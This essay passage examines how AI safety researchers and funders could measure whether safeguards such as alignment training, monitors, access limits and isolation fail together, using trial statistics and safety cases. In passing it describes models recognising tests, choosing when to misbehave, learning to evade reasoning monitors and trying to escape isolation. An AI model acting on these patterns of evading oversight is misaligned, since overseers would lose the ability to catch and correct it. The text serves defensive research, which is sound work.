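Similar failure rates are weak evidence that two methods fail together. If each fails on 20 per cent of cases, the rate at which both fail could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, depending on how many failures they share.

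A jump in capability can also increase joint failures without any common cause. If two independent safeguards each go from failing 10 per cent of the time to 40 per cent, joint failures rise from 1 per cent to 16 per cent. This sharp rise in total risk is a good reason to slow down, but q has risen too, and with k = 3 the threshold for work on the common cause is now about 0.36. A funder who saw only the increase in joint failures might pay for new foundations when ordinary repairs would do more.

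The result of ARC's bet on explaining neural networks would mainly affect k. If early results raised a project's chance of halving c from the earlier example's 10 per cent to 50 per cent, k would fall from 10 to 2 and the threshold would fall to 0.077. The funder's expected c of 0.082 would then exceed the threshold, so the funder should switch to work on the common cause even though its estimate of c has not changed.

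Failure would probably also lower the chances of success for related projects, such as the most ambitious interpretability research. But it would not change c, so the funder should not treat it as evidence that present safeguards are sound.

### How to measure dependence

A sound measurement tests every safeguard on the same cases. For example, limits on access might fail to block 200 of 1,000 harmful actions, while a monitor misses 150. Researchers can count how many actions get past both safeguards if these results come from the same test, but not if they come from separate ones. If 90 actions get past both, the monitor misses 45 per cent of the actions that the limits on access fail to block, where it is needed most, and 7.5 per cent of the others. The overall failure rates, 20 and 15 per cent, don't reveal this difference.

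Alignment and monitoring need a slightly different comparison, since a monitor has nothing to catch while a system behaves well. Researchers can plant examples of misbehaviour to estimate the monitor's general miss rate, then compare that with its miss rate for misbehaviour that alignment training failed to remove. If the monitor misses 15 per cent of the planted examples but 45 per cent of the genuine ones, the misbehaviour that survives training is also harder to detect. The comparison is fair only if the planted examples are otherwise similar to the genuine ones, which may be hard to arrange.

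The researchers should repeat the test with different model families and training methods, which can reveal a common cause. If the overlap in failures disappears when they change the training method but not when they change the pretrained model, the training method is the likely source. They should also check for overlap among equally difficult cases. If it remains, that suggests a shared design flaw. If it disappears, that suggests the safeguards fail together only because the same cases are hard for each of them. Both kinds of overlap increase the risk, but they require different research.

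Dung and Mai ask for dedicated empirical work on whether techniques share failure modes. They also propose that researchers who describe the limitations of a new safety proposal consider how far other proposals share them. This would take less work than dedicated studies. It would not produce failure rates, but it would help a funder decide which pairs of safeguards to test first.

Companies can collect some of the data during normal operation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system in which a first screen passes most activity as harmless. OpenAI then sends a random 5 per cent of the passed activity to further review. If the reviewers find nine genuine problems in that sample, the first screen has probably let through about 180 in total.

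This estimate is too low because it leaves out problems that both the screen and the reviewers miss, which are the joint failures the funder cares about. Planted cases avoid this because the researchers already know the right answer. The sampling also provides no data on the first screen for OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which go straight to the next layer of review.

### How many trials are enough?

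Suppose researchers run n independent trials and see no joint failures. If the true rate of joint failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If researchers run 300 trials without a joint failure, the upper bound on the joint failure rate is about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure.

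Even after 3,000 trials, researchers know little about how often control fails when alignment has already failed. If alignment fails in 1 per cent of trials, only about 30 of the 3,000 test this. Even if control works in all 30, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases is still about 10 per cent. It is more efficient to collect cases where alignment has already failed and test control on those.

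Choosing a research budget takes far less data than showing that a dangerous system is safe to deploy. The funder in the example only has to decide whether control fails in about 70 per cent of alignment failures or about 24 per cent. The funder should switch to work on the common cause if control fails in at least five of ten independent alignment failures. This rule gives the right answer about 95 per cent of the time if c is 0.25 and about 93 per cent of the time if c is 0.01. A small study may therefore be enough to redirect research money.

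Both calculations assume independent trials, but cases that involve the same model are not fully independent, because a flaw in that model affects all of them. If 3,000 cases are spread evenly over 30 models, and outcomes for the same model have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of roughly 275. The upper bound on joint failures is then about 0.011 instead of 0.001. More cases from the same 30 models would lower this bound very little, so the researchers would do better to test more models.

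The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the situations that matter. A system that chooses when to misbehave can avoid cases where the safeguards are strong. A clean record is also weak evidence if the system behaves well because it recognises the test, since alignment and control would then both appear to work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels of this awareness at which work must stop.

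### What tests on present systems cannot exclude

Tests on present systems can reveal a common cause of failure, but they cannot rule out one that appears only when systems become more capable. Dung and Mai consider their question inherently uncertain because it concerns how techniques would behave in new circumstances.

In the example, the funder's 30 per cent could consist of a 15 per cent chance that the common cause already exists in present systems and will persist, and a 15 per cent chance that it will appear only in later ones. The funder wants to protect the later systems, but the test can detect only a cause that already exists.

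| Result on present systems | Expected c for later systems |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.082 |
| The original test finds separate failures | 0.063 |
| Perfect tests find no common cause | 0.052 |
| The original test finds joint failure | 0.121 |
| Perfect tests find a common cause | 0.25 |

Unfavorable evidence can more than triple the expected c, but favorable evidence from present systems cannot bring it below 0.052. If work on the common cause cost no more than ordinary research, the threshold for ending that work would be 0.04, so successful tests on present systems could never justify ending it.

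OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. It is encouraging that people noticed these failures in time to respond, but good results in the earlier tests would have been poor evidence about how this model would behave.

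Repeating the measurement on each generation of systems would give a better basis for extrapolation than a single test. If control fails in 20 per cent of alignment failures in one generation, 30 per cent in the next and 45 per cent in the third, a funder has reason to act before the figure reaches 70 per cent. OpenAI reports that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models.

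This proposal could produce the series of measurements a funder needs, provided companies place their models on a common scale. OpenAI would base the scale partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

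Researchers could make the series more informative by stating, before a company trains its next system, how often they expect each safeguard to fail on a fixed set of cases and how much they expect the failures to overlap. A run of accurate predictions would be some evidence against a sudden change, but it would do little to persuade Soares, who expects good scores until the change happens. No test on present systems can resolve that part of the disagreement, but progress in explaining how networks work might.

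### Could safety cases reveal dependence?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. A safety case that relies on several safeguards has to combine them, which should reveal any assumptions about dependence between them. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a method in which developers can assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. They also have to look for interactions between subsystems that could cause an unacceptable outcome. If a developer claims that alignment and isolation each fail 10 per cent of the time and that both fail together 1 per cent of the time, a reader can see that the claim assumes independence and ask for the evidence.

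Reliable numbers will be scarce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports very significant difficulties in obtaining credible quantitative assessments, and no known standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess their confidence. It still recommends doing so systematically, with people from outside the company helping to search for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail.

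A list of defeaters could help a funder even without probabilities, because a defeater that appears under two safeguards may be a common cause of failure. For example, a safety case might cite a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment, and its failure to escape in other tests as evidence that isolation works. The possibility that the model recognised it was being tested in both cases would weaken both claims.

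OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but apply only to reinforcement learning and not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

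Some of the guidelines could produce evidence about dependence between safeguards. OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them, which would let investigators apply several safeguards to the same cases afterwards. Mowshowitz lists stress tests and root-cause investigations among the guidelines' other elements, and these investigations may find that several failures share a cause. Another guideline could reduce dependence directly. OpenAI wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitors that read this reasoning.

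But Mowshowitz's list doesn't include an estimate of how often one safeguard fails when another has failed. He also objects that the guidelines don't count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard prevents it. Excluding those attempts distorts measures of dependence. If a system makes 100 harmful attempts and control stops 90 of them, control fails in 10 per cent of alignment failures. If a company records only the 10 successful attempts, control will appear to fail every time. The prevented attempts are also the best evidence a funder could have that control works when alignment fails.

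By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-wide limits as a model gains wider access. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are enough. Any such judgement includes an assumption about how far the protections fail together, which the company could state and defend.

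OpenAI also has its strongest models continuously try to break through their isolation. If it ran its monitors during these attempts and published how often the isolation and the monitors both failed, outsiders would have part of the measurement described above. They still wouldn't know whether another company's safeguards fail on the same cases. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could run the same test on all three companies' safeguards, if the companies agreed to keep the test cases out of their training data and to publish the overlap in failures as well as the separate scores.
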